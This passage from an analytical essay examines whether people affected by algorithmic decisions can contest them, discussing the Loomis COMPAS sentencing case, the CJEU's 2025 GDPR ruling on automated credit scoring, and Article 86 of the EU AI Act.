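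Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled 7–0 against Loomis in 2016, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct any wrong answers and use other facts about himself to argue that the score was mistaken.

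The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel, judges must receive warnings with the scores, including that the method is secret, nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and some studies question whether it classifies too many black offenders as high risk. Judges may not use a score to lengthen or shorten a sentence. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson added that a judge who considers such a tool must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record.

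Loomis therefore had far less than full access, and arguably too little to contest the score. He could challenge the data but not how COMPAS used it. An expert witness testified that the court didn't even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The best defence of the ruling is that the judge had to give his own reasons for the sentence, which the score was not supposed to determine.

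A person who can see an error in the data may still be unable to show that it affected the decision. The paper on public trust in criminal justice mentions a prisoner in New York who lost his chance of parole because of an error in a program's input data. Trade secrecy prevented him from proving that the error had affected the result. The company could have settled the question by correcting the error and running the program again, without revealing how the program worked.

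European law demands more for some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 on what that includes.

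The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that an authority or court weighs the interests on both sides if a firm says that the information includes a trade secret.

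This plainly requires reasons sufficient to contest the decision, and full access to the algorithm would not satisfy it. It also goes beyond what Muralidharan and Savulescu ask for, since a good argument made up afterwards by a second program would presumably not count as the procedure the firm actually applied. But the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA extended the right to credit scores on which another company "draws strongly". A person whose bank manager gave the score little weight might not have this right.

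Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human makes the decision. People who think such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They would not get access to the system's workings. Whether the explanation would be enough for them to contest the decision depends on how much detail courts think the "main elements" include.

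Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already. But it depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so it may have little practical effect until December 2027.

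Human officials have comparable duties. In Wisconsin, a judge who doesn't explain the reasoning behind a sentence makes a legal error, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. Neither rule requires officials to disclose their entire thought process. An appeal court normally considers whether the stated reasons support the decision, which is closer to asking for a justification than an explanation. Some human decisions, such as convictions by American juries, come with no reasons, and a defendant who wants to contest the verdict has to work from the trial evidence and the judge's instructions.

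A judge's motives still matter, however, because a defendant in Wisconsin can challenge a sentence by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the judge relied on an improper factor. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, and the court rejected this partly because he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. It is very hard to prove what influenced a judge, because nobody can repeat the judge's decision with only the defendant's sex changed, as Northpointe could have done with COMPAS.
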